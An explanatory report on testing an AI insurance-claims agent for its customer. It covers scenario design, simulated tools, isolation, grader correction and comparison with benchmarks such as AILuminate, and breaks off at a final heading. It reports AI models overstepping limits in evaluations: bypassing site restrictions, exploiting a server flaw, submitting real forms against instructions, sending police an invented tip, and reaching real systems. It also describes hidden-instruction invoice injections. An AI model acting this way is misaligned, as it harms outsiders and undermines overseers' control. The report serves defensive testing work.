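Substitute data can mislead, as Anthropic found when it let outside researchers study Claude conversations in 2026. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, where they could check the answers against the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on the Claude data. WildChat's conversations were at least real, so insurance claims invented by a provider could differ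 even more from the data they replace.

Customer-run tests resemble early access, except that the provider supplies the attack texts and grading rules, and the insurer reports only counts, such as 12 wrongful approvals in 300 real claims. The model usually still runs on the provider's servers, so the claims pass through them as they do in everyday use. The insurer's retention terms determine whether copies remain there. The insurer also still decides what the claims are used for, which puts it in the stronger legal position after *Digi*.

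This is the most realistic of the five methods, but the provider learns little about why the model failed. The 12 wrongful approvals might have 12 different causes or all come from one badly scanned form. Some might be correct payments that the grader misjudged. The insurer could help by sending a rewritten version of each failure along with the count.

In aggregate analysis, software reads a large amount of real traffic and releases only summaries. Anthropic Insights, the tool behind the 2026 research project, works this way. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers, Claude writes a description of each group, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Research teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied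 about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The Imperial College specialists could not identify anyone from the results when given two weeks and $1,000 worth of Claude use.

This method protects privacy well, but its summaries are a poor source of tests. A summary like "users dispute insurance decisions" doesn't include an actual insurance claim that a tester could give the model. Mistakes in the summaries are also hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when everything went well. Anthropic strongly advises against using the summaries to measure how common a harm is.

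The project also excluded business customers on Team and Enterprise plans or the API. Extending it to them would be difficult because customers with zero data retention leave no stored conversations to analyse, and a minimum group size would hide any use that only a few companies have. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would hide more of these uses. Aggregate analysis might still show a provider that many customers handle insurance claims, for example, so it would know whom to ask for a disclosure.

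For the claims agent, it is probably best to use both rewritten and real claims. The provider could keep a set of rewritten claims and test every new model on them. Once a year, the insurer could run the same test on real claims and compare the failure rates. If the agent failed on 1% of the rewritten claims and 4% of the real ones, the rewritten claims would be too easy.

### Adding noise to a count

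Published counts can also reveal an individual customer's results. Suppose a provider reports that 3 of 40 participating customers had at least one failure. Then the insurer joins, and the provider next reports 4 of 41. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows that the insurer joined can work out that its agent failed at least once.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical way to limit such leaks by adding random noise to published figures. It requires that adding or removing any one customer changes the probability of any published result by no more than a certain factor. In symbols, if $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of data that differ by one customer, $M$ is the method that produces the published figure, and $S$ is any set of possible figures, then

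$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects more. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 2.7.

The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that one customer can change the figure. Here it is 1, because each customer either had a failure or didn't. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$, so here the scale is 1. The standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

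The noise is large compared with a true count of 3. It will move the count by more than 1 about 37% of the time, and by more than 3 about 5% of the time. If the published figure is 3, the true number could plausibly be from 0 to 6, which is 0% to 15% of the 40 customers. If 300 of 4,000 customers had failures, the same noise would hardly matter.

The provider can add less noise by counting customers instead of failures. If it published the total number of wrongful payments, and one customer could account for up to 1,000 of them, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1,400. Publishing more counts also weakens privacy, because their epsilons add up. To publish ten counts with a total epsilon of 1, the provider could give each an epsilon of 0.1, but the standard deviation of the noise in each would then rise to about 14.

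In this example, the provider adds the noise after seeing the true answers, so the noise protects the insurer only from people who read the published report. Each customer could also hide its result from the provider by randomising its answer before sending it. With an epsilon of 1, a customer would give the true answer about 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The provider could correct the total for the expected number of false answers, but with 40 customers the corrected count would have a standard deviation of about 6, twice the true number of failures. With so few participants, the provider would do better to collect exact counts under a confidentiality agreement and publish none of them until many more customers have joined.

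## Turning a disclosed use case into a test

Suppose the insurer gives its provider the claims agent's instructions and tool definitions, a few pages on how payments work, and forty rewritten claims. The two companies haven't yet agreed on what counts as a mistake, and the agent has nothing to pay claims with, so they first have to list the possible harms, write scenarios in which those harms could happen, and rebuild the harness with simulated tools. Then the provider varies the inputs, settles the grading rules, runs the test several times, checks the grader by hand, and returns the findings to the insurer. Most of the evidence on how well these steps work comes from related kinds of testing. All the insurer's figures are invented.

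### Listing the harms with the customer

"Prompt injection" is too vague an entry for a list of harms, because a tester could end up measuring whether the model repeats a hidden sentence, which hurts nobody. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) recommends recording who or what could suffer, the bad outcome, where the trouble enters, what the system has authority to do, and how the trouble leads to the outcome. For the white text in the invoice, the insurer could lose money by paying an excluded claim. The text enters through a PDF attachment, and the agent has authority to approve up to 500 euros without asking anyone.

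The provider has to get most of this from the customer. NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation* advises asking for three things at the start: the raw inputs exactly as the model receives them, the customer's method of scoring answers, and an explanation of what users expect and which failures do real damage. The guide is about measuring performance, so a risk tester would also need to ask about past incidents and near misses. The clerk who reviews approvals may know more about these than the manager who signed the contract.

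This step can fail because each side lists the harms it already knows. Claims staff know about fraud but may never have seen a model report a check it didn't do. The insurer also has more reason to think of overpayments than of claims the agent wrongly rejects, because wrongful rejections save it money. The provider should ask specifically about harm to claimants, since they aren't at the meeting.

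### What LITMUS automates

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM Research that could help with the list. A user gives LITMUS a short description of a use case, and it assesses which of 24 categories of AI risk apply.

The tool first turns each pairing into a claim, such as "loss of privacy is a risk in AI claims handling". A language model splits this into narrower claims about parts of the job, such as reading medical notes or writing letters. LITMUS searches the web for evidence on each narrower claim and estimates the probability that the evidence supports it. If more than half of the narrower claims have support, the tool marks the risk as relevant. It then fills in a *risk card* with the relevant risks and their supporting documents.

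LITMUS also produces what its developers call a tailored dataset, which consists of pairs of use cases and risks with evidence attached. It contains no prompts, simulated tools or grading rules, so the provider would still have to write the test.

The researchers evaluated LITMUS on 320 pairs, each consisting of a system and a risk. For 200 of them, they took incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and had a language model rewrite each incident as a neutral description of the system before anything went wrong. ChatGPT wrote the other 120, in which the risk doesn't apply to the system. LITMUS identified 196 of the 200 real risks, but it also found a risk in 33 of the other 120 pairs.

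These results give an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1. F1 combines *precision*, the share of reported risks that are real, with *recall*, the share of real risks the tool reports. The score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that answered "yes" to all 320 pairs would get 0.77. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model that answered the same questions directly, got 0.92.

LITMUS did outperform GPT-OSS-120B when the researchers reversed the wording and asked whether a risk did *not* apply. LITMUS reported 11 false risks, for an F1 score of 0.91, while GPT-OSS-120B reported 55, for an F1 score of 0.87. LITMUS also cites documents that exist, whereas fewer than one in five of the 75 GPT-OSS-120B citations the researchers checked had the right author, year, venue and link.

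The F1 score measures only whether LITMUS can match a description to a broad category of risk. It doesn't measure how likely or serious the risk is, whether the list is complete, or whether a test based on the card would catch a failing model. One sample card, for a system that analyses data on vehicle fleets, includes a risk that would be of little use to a fleet manager. It lists exposure to toxic content with a probability of 0.98, on the grounds that AI training data from public websites probably contains some.

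The tool can also miss real risks. One description came from the property company Zillow, which shut its Offers division after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS found papers about accurate house-price models and ruled out poor reliability as a risk. Because it treats a lack of evidence as a "no", it will also tend to miss dangers that nobody has written about.

For the claims agent, LITMUS would probably list privacy, security and fraud, which would make a decent agenda for the first meeting. But the list wouldn't show that relatives often book the insurer's trips and open the letters.

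### Writing the scenarios

A scenario puts one possible harm into a specific situation for which the customer has decided the right answer. The insurer and its provider settle on 12 types. In one, a claimant submits the same dental bill twice, and in another, treatment began before the policy started. Others involve an invoice with hidden instructions, a letter addressed to the relative who booked the trip, and a policy database that stops responding halfway through a claim. One type consists of ordinary claims that the agent should pay, because otherwise an agent that rejected every claim would score very well.

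Commercial tools can generate some scenarios automatically. Microsoft offers a service in which one model attacks a customer's application and a second model labels the responses. The customer only has to supply a connection to the application. The service checks for violent or sexual content, copyrighted text and successful jailbreaks, so it would not test what happens when someone submits the same dental bill twice. Microsoft advises customers to keep doing manual testing suited to their own field and users.

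NVIDIA tells test builders not to clean up messy documents and is wary of synthetic examples, because a test should match what the system receives in real use. This advice conflicts with rewriting claims to protect privacy. The insurer can reduce the conflict by having the rewriter change the people and places but keep flaws such as missing pages, crooked scans and contradictory dates.

Real examples can also mislead. If the agent makes the same mistake in ten of the insurer's forty claims, the provider should ask whether the agent makes it often or whether an employee collected examples of it after a complaint.

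### Rebuilding the harness

The provider needs to reproduce the model's input as well as its instructions. For example, the insurer's software might extract the text from each PDF and send that to the model, in which case white text would look the same as the rest of the invoice. If the software instead sends a picture of the page, the white text may not be visible. A tester who didn't know which method the insurer used could report a serious weakness that the insurer's system doesn't have, or miss a real one.

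This is why NVIDIA asks for the raw requests. If a customer can't provide them, the guide suggests converting whatever the customer has and asking them to verify the result. The provider should also record the version of everything it copied, including the model, the instructions and the payment limit. The insurer may change its instructions the following week, and the test would then no longer match the deployed agent.

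### Replacing live tools with simulated ones

A test of a claims agent has to include tools, because the agent can't pay anyone without them. Using the real tools would be reckless because, as Williams and colleagues point out, an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. An exact copy of every system may be impossible to build, so testers use simulations.

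The simplest simulation is a table of prepared answers. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes one in which each entry links a tool and its inputs to a response. A separate component recognises requests that mean the same thing in different words, and any other request gets a default reply. This works while the agent does what the tester expected, but a risk tester most wants to see the unexpected actions. If the agent tries to pay the claimant's brother and gets a default reply, the tester learns little about what it would have done next.

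A programmer can instead write code that imitates each tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested this with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace software suite, and 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. Simulators based only on the tools' documentation tended to return generic error messages. Those that also used records of the tools' behavior reproduced the specific error codes and formats, and scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity. So the insurer should send some recorded responses, including failures, along with its tool definitions.

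In a third approach, a language model simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues used this method to replay about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, but in the replay GPT-5.5 took the final turn while another instance of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

The researchers gave the simulator four aids. The original session let it return the same result when the new model made the same request, and reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A copy of the code from the time of the session let it run many commands instead of simulating them. A database of past responses showed it what each tool's output normally looked like, and read-only network access let it look up what a request would have returned. Each aid they tested made the simulations more convincing, and the improvements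 seemed to add up. With all four, the judge model did little better than chance at identifying the real session.

A simulation could convince a judge and still contain an important error, such as an incorrect account balance. The researchers' other check is more reassuring. When GPT-5.4 repeated the final turn of its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. But in coding, a simulator can run the actual command in a copy of the actual files. To do the same, the insurer would have to restore its claims history as it stood on the day of each claim.

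The simulation also has to record what the agent has done. Once the agent pays the first dental bill, the claims history should show that payment. If it doesn't, the agent can't recognise the second bill as a duplicate, and the test will count the simulator's mistake as the agent's. Missing restrictions cause a similar problem. Palia and colleagues warn that a simulated tool may leave out the access controls that matter most in the real product, and the test will then record losses that the insurer's software would have prevented.

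The insurer's engineers could catch many of these faults by sending the same fifty requests to both the real and simulated tools, using an account with no real claims. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) suggests comparing the responses on format, facts, consistency with earlier steps, completeness, and the handling of errors and empty results.

Even good simulations may make results harder to grade. In an experiment in *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used simulated ones, but 87.5% of failures in both cases. The experiment measured whether agents finished their work, not whether they made the right decisions, and an agent can finish by paying a claim it should have refused.

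### Keeping the test away from the real world

Simulated tools protect outsiders only if the model can't reach the real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

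Several of these accidents could easily happen in a test of a claims agent. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of another form, but it submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In a separate run, the same model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms.

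A tester can also mistakenly believe that a test is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained access to outside organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases, and the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts for more.

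The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. All of these cybersecurity tests were much more dangerous than a claims test, because the models were trying to break into computer systems and ran without their usual safeguards. But a claims agent that can send email could still write to a real traveller about an invented diagnosis.

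Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also built a classifier to detect models trying to escape their test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

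For the claims agent, the provider should run the test on a network that connects only to the model and the simulated tools. The provider should leave out working passwords and payment keys, use invented email addresses that can't receive mail, and have someone try to reach the internet from inside the network before the first run. Isolation makes the test somewhat less realistic. If the real agent looks up exchange rates or clinics online, the provider has to supply saved copies of those pages, and the agent may request a page that nobody saved.

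### Variants, grading rules and repeated runs

The provider makes 25 variants of each of the 12 scenario types, or 300 test claims. In the hidden-instruction scenario, it varies the instruction's wording, language and position in the file, as well as the invoice amount. Changing only the names would test the same trick 25 times. The provider also puts copies of some invoices, without the hidden text, among the ordinary claims. If the agent makes the same mistake on both versions, the hidden text probably isn't the cause.

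Small changes to a scenario can alter the right answer. Moving a treatment date a week earlier might put it before the start of the policy, so the agent should refuse a claim it would otherwise have been right to pay. One of the insurer's claims handlers therefore needs to check the variants as well as the original scenarios.

The two companies then write down what counts as a failure. Palia and colleagues distinguish between the actions a model reports, the tool calls it makes, the tool's responses, the resulting changes, and whether the model had permission. These may not match. For example, the agent may write that it has checked the policy when the log contains no request to the policy database. It may also request a payment that the software blocks, which the insurer would want to count separately from money it lost.

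For wrongful payments, a simple program can compare the simulated payment records with the insurer's list of correct decisions. Letters are harder to check because they can reveal an illness without naming it. For example, "We have paid for your stay at the Lindenhof clinic" reveals a psychiatric illness if the clinic treats only psychiatric patients. A person or another model has to judge such sentences, and the rules should include examples.

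The companies should try the rules on a few claims, correct them, and then keep them unchanged. If they can still change a rule after seeing the results, they may be tempted to decide that an embarrassing failure doesn't count. Even an honest choice of threshold affects the result. In Microsoft's service, the "defect rate" is the share of test items above a chosen level of severity, so two customers who choose different levels could get different rates from identical responses.

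Finally, the provider runs each of the 300 claims five times, for a total of 1,500 runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent fails on a claim 20% of the time, a single run will probably miss the problem, but five runs have a 67% chance of catching it at least once. If it fails 5% of the time, five runs have only a 23% chance. The provider has to reset the simulated records before each run, or the agent will see payments from the previous run and reject a valid claim as a duplicate.

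The provider learns less from five runs of one claim than from single runs of five different claims. If one badly scanned form confuses the agent every time, the test records five failures with a single cause. Statisticians estimate this loss of information with the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per claim and $\rho$ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five runs per claim and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 1,500 runs would be about as informative as 500 runs on different claims.

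### Checking the grader by hand

The grader flags 18 of the 1,500 runs. Two of the insurer's claims handlers read all 18 and confirm 12 failures, or 0.8% of the runs. The agent was right in the other six. In one of them, the grader failed to account for the winter sports cover that the traveller had paid extra for.

Reading only the flagged runs corrects the false alarms but not the misses. The handlers therefore also read 200 runs, chosen at random from the 1,482 that the grader didn't flag, and find one failure. If the other unflagged runs are similar, the grader missed about 1,482 ÷ 200, or 7.4, failures altogether. The estimated failure rate becomes

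$$\frac{12+7.4}{1500}\approx 1.3\%.$$

This estimate is shaky because it depends heavily on one run. The handlers found one failure in their sample of 200, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with 1 to 38 failures among all the unflagged runs. That puts the total between 13 and 50, or 0.9% to 3.3% of all runs. Even if the handlers had found no failures in their sample, the grader could plausibly have missed about 20.

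The check also reveals how good the grader is. It caught about 12 of 19 failures, or 62%, and wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the harmless runs. The provider can use these figures to correct the raw results of later tests. If $s$ is the share of failures that the grader flags, $f$ is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, and $\theta$ is the true failure rate, then the share of all runs it flags should be

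$$p=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose the grader flags 30 of 1,500 runs, or 2%, when the provider tests its next model. The formula gives a true failure rate of about 2.6%. This estimate is valid only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models, which it may not if the new model reveals medical details in subtler ways. The handlers should therefore check at least a small sample each time.

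Statisticians have developed several versions of this correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few expensive human labels with many cheap ones from a model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the uncorrected rate is generally biased, and argues that the margin of error should reflect the sizes of both the test and the human check. In simulations for *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), margins of error that ignored the grader's mistakes were too narrow. For the claims agent, the 200 runs that people read contribute far more uncertainty than the grader's mistakes on any single claim, so the insurer would gain more by having people read another 400 runs than by repeating the test.

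People make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if a tester treats human labels as the truth, the grader's apparent accuracy measures how often it agrees with the people who labeled the data. That agreement may be less informative than it seems, because even experts disagree with each other. When three experts reviewed samples of LITMUS's output, any two gave the same answer only 72% of the time on average.

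People and the model can also disagree because they follow different rules. Microsoft's automated labels matched human ones well for sexual content and self-harm but less well for violence and hate, which Microsoft attributed partly to the guidelines for people and for the model, which had come to differ. The insurer's two handlers should use the grader's rules, label each run independently without seeing the grader's verdict, and ask a third colleague to settle disagreements.

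### Why the test rate is not the deployment rate

The provider chose the scenarios to look for failures, so the test contains a much higher share of difficult claims than the insurer normally receives. The rates of 0.8% and 1.3% therefore don't show how often the agent will fail on real claims. Palia and colleagues warn against using a test designed to find failures to estimate how common they are.

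Nine of the 12 confirmed failures occurred in the 125 runs with hidden instructions, and the other three occurred in the remaining 1,375. Hidden instructions appear in one-twelfth of the test runs. If the insurer believes they appear in only 0.5% of real claims, the provider can weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of real claims.

| Type of claim | Test runs | Confirmed failures | Failure rate | Share of real claims | Contribution to weighted rate |
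|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden instructions | 125 | 9 | 7.2% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| All others | 1,375 | 3 | 0.22% | 99.5% | 0.22% |
| Total | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% | 100% | about 0.25% |

The weighted rate is less than a third of the test rate. The insurer's priorities may also change, because hidden instructions caused three-quarters of the failures in the test but would cause only about one in seven in real use. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach of sampling more heavily from the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the oversampling.

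The 0.25% doesn't yet include the failures that the grader missed, and how much they would raise it depends on which runs they were in. If the estimated seven were all among the hidden-instruction runs, the weighted rate would rise only to about 0.28%. If they were all among the other claims, it would rise to about 0.79%, because those claims make up nearly all of the insurer's work. The single failure in the sample isn't enough to show which is closer to the truth. The handlers would do better to check more of the unflagged runs that resemble everyday claims.

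The weights are uncertain too. The insurer could estimate the share of claims with hidden instructions by searching old attachments for white text, but it would miss tricks it didn't know to look for. The share could also change quickly if fraudsters learned that the method worked. If 5% of claims had hidden instructions, the weighted rate would be about 0.57%, even though the agent would be no worse.

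The "all others" row has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 11 scenario types appear equally often in the test, while most real claims are ordinary. Ideally, the provider should weight each type separately, but three failures are too few to give a useful rate for each. Even if the agent never failed on a given type in 125 runs, its true failure rate on that type could be as high as 2.4%, or higher if repeated runs of the same claim tend to give the same result.

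### Returning the findings to the customer

The 12 failed runs are more useful to the insurer than the percentages. For each one, the provider should send the claim, the agent's actions, the rule the agent broke, and the versions of the model and harness. The claims handlers can then point out any mistakes in the test. For example, a payment that looked wrongful may have been allowed under an exception that nobody had mentioned, in which case the provider should correct the test's expected answer and recalculate the rate.

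The insurer could remove invisible text from invoices before the agent reads them, or have the payment software reject a second payment for the same invoice number. The provider could train its next model to resist hidden instructions, as far as the contract allows. The insurer shouldn't wait for a precise failure rate before fixing a weakness that anyone with a PDF editor could exploit.

After a fix, the provider should test the agent on claims that neither company used while developing the fix. The insurer might have blocked white text but not tiny grey text, and the original 25 invoices wouldn't reveal the difference. The provider should also rerun the ordinary claims, because a filter that deletes faint text could also delete the date from a faded dental receipt.

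## How this differs from benchmark testing

The provider in the example wrote 300 test claims for one insurer's agent. The agent's results on those claims can show how it handles that one job, whereas a benchmark can compare the agent's model with other models.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, makes a good contrast because its developers have documented it in detail. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that brings together universities and technology companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

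### What goes into the test

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write most of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts, which are meant to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. The prompts cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, weapons, defamation, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Half are worded like requests from people who ask for harmful help outright, and half like requests from people who know a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer.

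Ghosh and colleagues' prompts don't show what people usually ask chatbots. They thought using recorded prompts would be almost impossible, given users' privacy and the subject matter. They compared the length of their prompts with that of messages from real chatbot users, but their appendix lists a fuller comparison with a deployed system as a safeguard they didn't adopt.

The insurer can avoid much of the privacy problem by rewriting its own claims, so its test starts from work that the agent really does. But its test isn't a random sample of real use either, because the insurer chose which forty claims to share and the provider then wrote variants that were likely to cause failures.

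AILuminate's results are more precise because an official run uses 12,000 prompts. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, chance will typically shift the measured rate by about 0.1 percentage points in a test of that size, and by about 0.6 points in a test of 300 claims. These figures cover only sampling error. The largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed was the automated grader, which flags many harmless answers because they tuned it to miss as few harmful ones as possible.

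### Who decides what counts as a failure

An MLCommons working group agreed on AILuminate's definitions, which had to suit general-purpose chatbots everywhere. A chatbot fails on privacy if it reveals sensitive, non-public information, such as a home address or bank details, that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. A letter that tells a relative about a traveller's psychiatric treatment might pass, because it doesn't obviously threaten the traveller's security in any of these ways.

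For medical, legal and financial advice, AILuminate's graders check only whether the answer includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct. Suppose an insurer's AI claims agent wrongly told a traveller that she had no legal right to appeal, then suggested that she consult a lawyer. AILuminate's rules would allow this answer, but the insurer would probably consider it a serious failure and could include a rule against it in its use-case test.

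But the insurer saves money when claims are wrongly rejected, so it has a stake in the definitions that MLCommons doesn't have. MLCommons also publishes its definitions, so critics can dispute them. Ghosh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the standard follows US cultural norms and that they finished it without a public comment period.

### How much of the system the test covers

AILuminate's testers send their prompts to a finished chatbot, so a grade can reflect the developer's safety filters as well as the model. The chatbot isn't given tools, files or permission to spend money during the test. If a developer changes a graded system's instructions, MLCommons requires the developer to present the new version as untested. By that rule, the insurer's agent is untested even if its model has an excellent grade.

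Benchmarks for agents include a harness. HarnessRisk, for example, gave agents mock payment services, and its results differed greatly between harnesses. But none of its harnesses had the insurer's policy database or 500-euro limit. The provider can include both in a use-case test, though it loses this advantage if it copies them badly.

### Comparing models and years

AILuminate's grades run from Poor to Excellent. Testers calculate the percentage of a system's answers that break the rules and divide it by the same percentage for a reference system, which they base on the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, around 1 earns Good, 1.5 or more earns Fair, and 3 or more earns Poor. Excellent requires that no more than 0.1% of answers break the rules, regardless of the reference system.

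A buyer can use these grades to compare two models tested on the same version of the benchmark, but not to compare results from different years. Suppose 2% of a model's answers break the rules. If the reference system also breaks them in 2% of its answers, the model is graded Good. If a later reference system breaks them in only 0.8%, the unchanged model has a ratio of 2.5 and is graded Fair.

The provider can also run two models on the insurer's 300 claims, and the insurer will probably care more about that comparison than about AILuminate grades. Comparing customers is much harder, because if a bank's agent fails 3% of its test runs and the insurer's fails 0.8%, the bank may have supplied harder scenarios. The insurer's results also stop being comparable from year to year once it raises its payment limit or rewrites its policies.

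A benchmark score may not predict how well a model will do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores might mislead an employer. For example, benchmark designers often prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

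In October 2026, the top models on Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, even though models reach top scores on new benchmarks every year. Epoch graded the quality of the work, not its risks, and a model that plans research well may still make mistakes such as paying the same dental bill twice.

Even two scores on the same benchmark may not be quite comparable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Including those nine could have moved Fable's average by about 7 points in an extreme case.

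### Public scrutiny and leakage

Outsiders can check a benchmark in ways they can't check the insurer's test. MLCommons publishes AILuminate's definitions, its testing software and 1,200 of its practice prompts. A university could run those prompts on a new model and publish the results without consulting the model's developer.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of the grader secret. A developer with a copy of the grader could block every answer it would flag and get a perfect score without making the model much safer. Outsiders therefore have to take the official grades partly on trust.

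Providers' safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. When evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's software refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't check the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

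*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and 196 remedies. The researchers used this list to build BenchRisk, which scores a benchmark from 0 to 100 on five qualities: whether it covers what it claims to cover, whether its results are unbiased, whether they are stable, whether users can understand them, and how long the benchmark stays useful.

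Each problem in BenchRisk has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points equal to the amount it reduces the risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

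McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks on how long they stay useful, and most did badly. AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test scored 52, but no other benchmark scored above 28. Academic researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, and the questions may then end up in training data.

A benchmark can also become less reliable while its questions remain secret, because each score gives the developer a little information about which changes help. Over several years of competitions, entrants ran the private ARC-AGI test about 10,000 times, and its creators suspect that the entries became too closely fitted to it.

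AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, but scored only 51 for coverage. Its lead deserves some scepticism, because several people worked on both projects and BenchRisk began as a list of problems that MLCommons had found in an earlier version of the benchmark. The scores also depend on judgement. Five reviewers separately assessed one benchmark, and all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 remedies.

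McGregor and colleagues didn't score use-case tests, but some of their concerns apply to them. They found that 16 of the 26 benchmarks had done nothing to avoid defining their task too broadly to cover properly. This problem is easier to avoid in the insurer's test, which covers only claims handling. But they also warn that using a language model to write test questions can favour or penalise particular models. A provider that uses its own model to rewrite the insurer's claims would run the same risk.

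The insurer's claims are unlikely to leak into training data through the public web, because nobody publishes them. The danger is that the provider, which holds the test, could keep adjusting its next model until it passes. The insurer could do as AILuminate does and give the provider one set of claims for practice while keeping another for an occasional official run.

The public would still have almost no way to check the results. If a provider announced that its model had passed forty customers' tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests were difficult or whether the graders had missed most of the failures.

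### Severe cases that no customer has met

Some failures would do so much damage that a provider has to look for them before any customer encounters one. Insurance claims don't contain requests for nerve gas recipes, so the claims test can't show whether the model would supply one. AILuminate includes 2,000 prompts about nerve gas, nuclear bombs and other indiscriminate weapons.

Sampling real conversations is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing it. OpenAI therefore still considers purpose-built tests better for rare but severe risks.

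Testing with fixed prompts can underestimate what a determined attacker could do. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval kept adapting its attacks to the model it was testing, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The insurer's test, which uses 25 invoices with hidden instructions, has the same weakness, because a fraudster whose first attempt fails can reword the instructions and try again.

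Real work can also reveal serious problems that test designers overlooked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared while staff were trying out a model built for long tasks, and that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It found that improving the model's performance on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging for use-case testing, although the incidents came from use by OpenAI's own staff and not by customers.

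As with the claims test, failure rates on deliberately difficult tests don't measure how often a model fails in real use. OpenAI gave this caution when it tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

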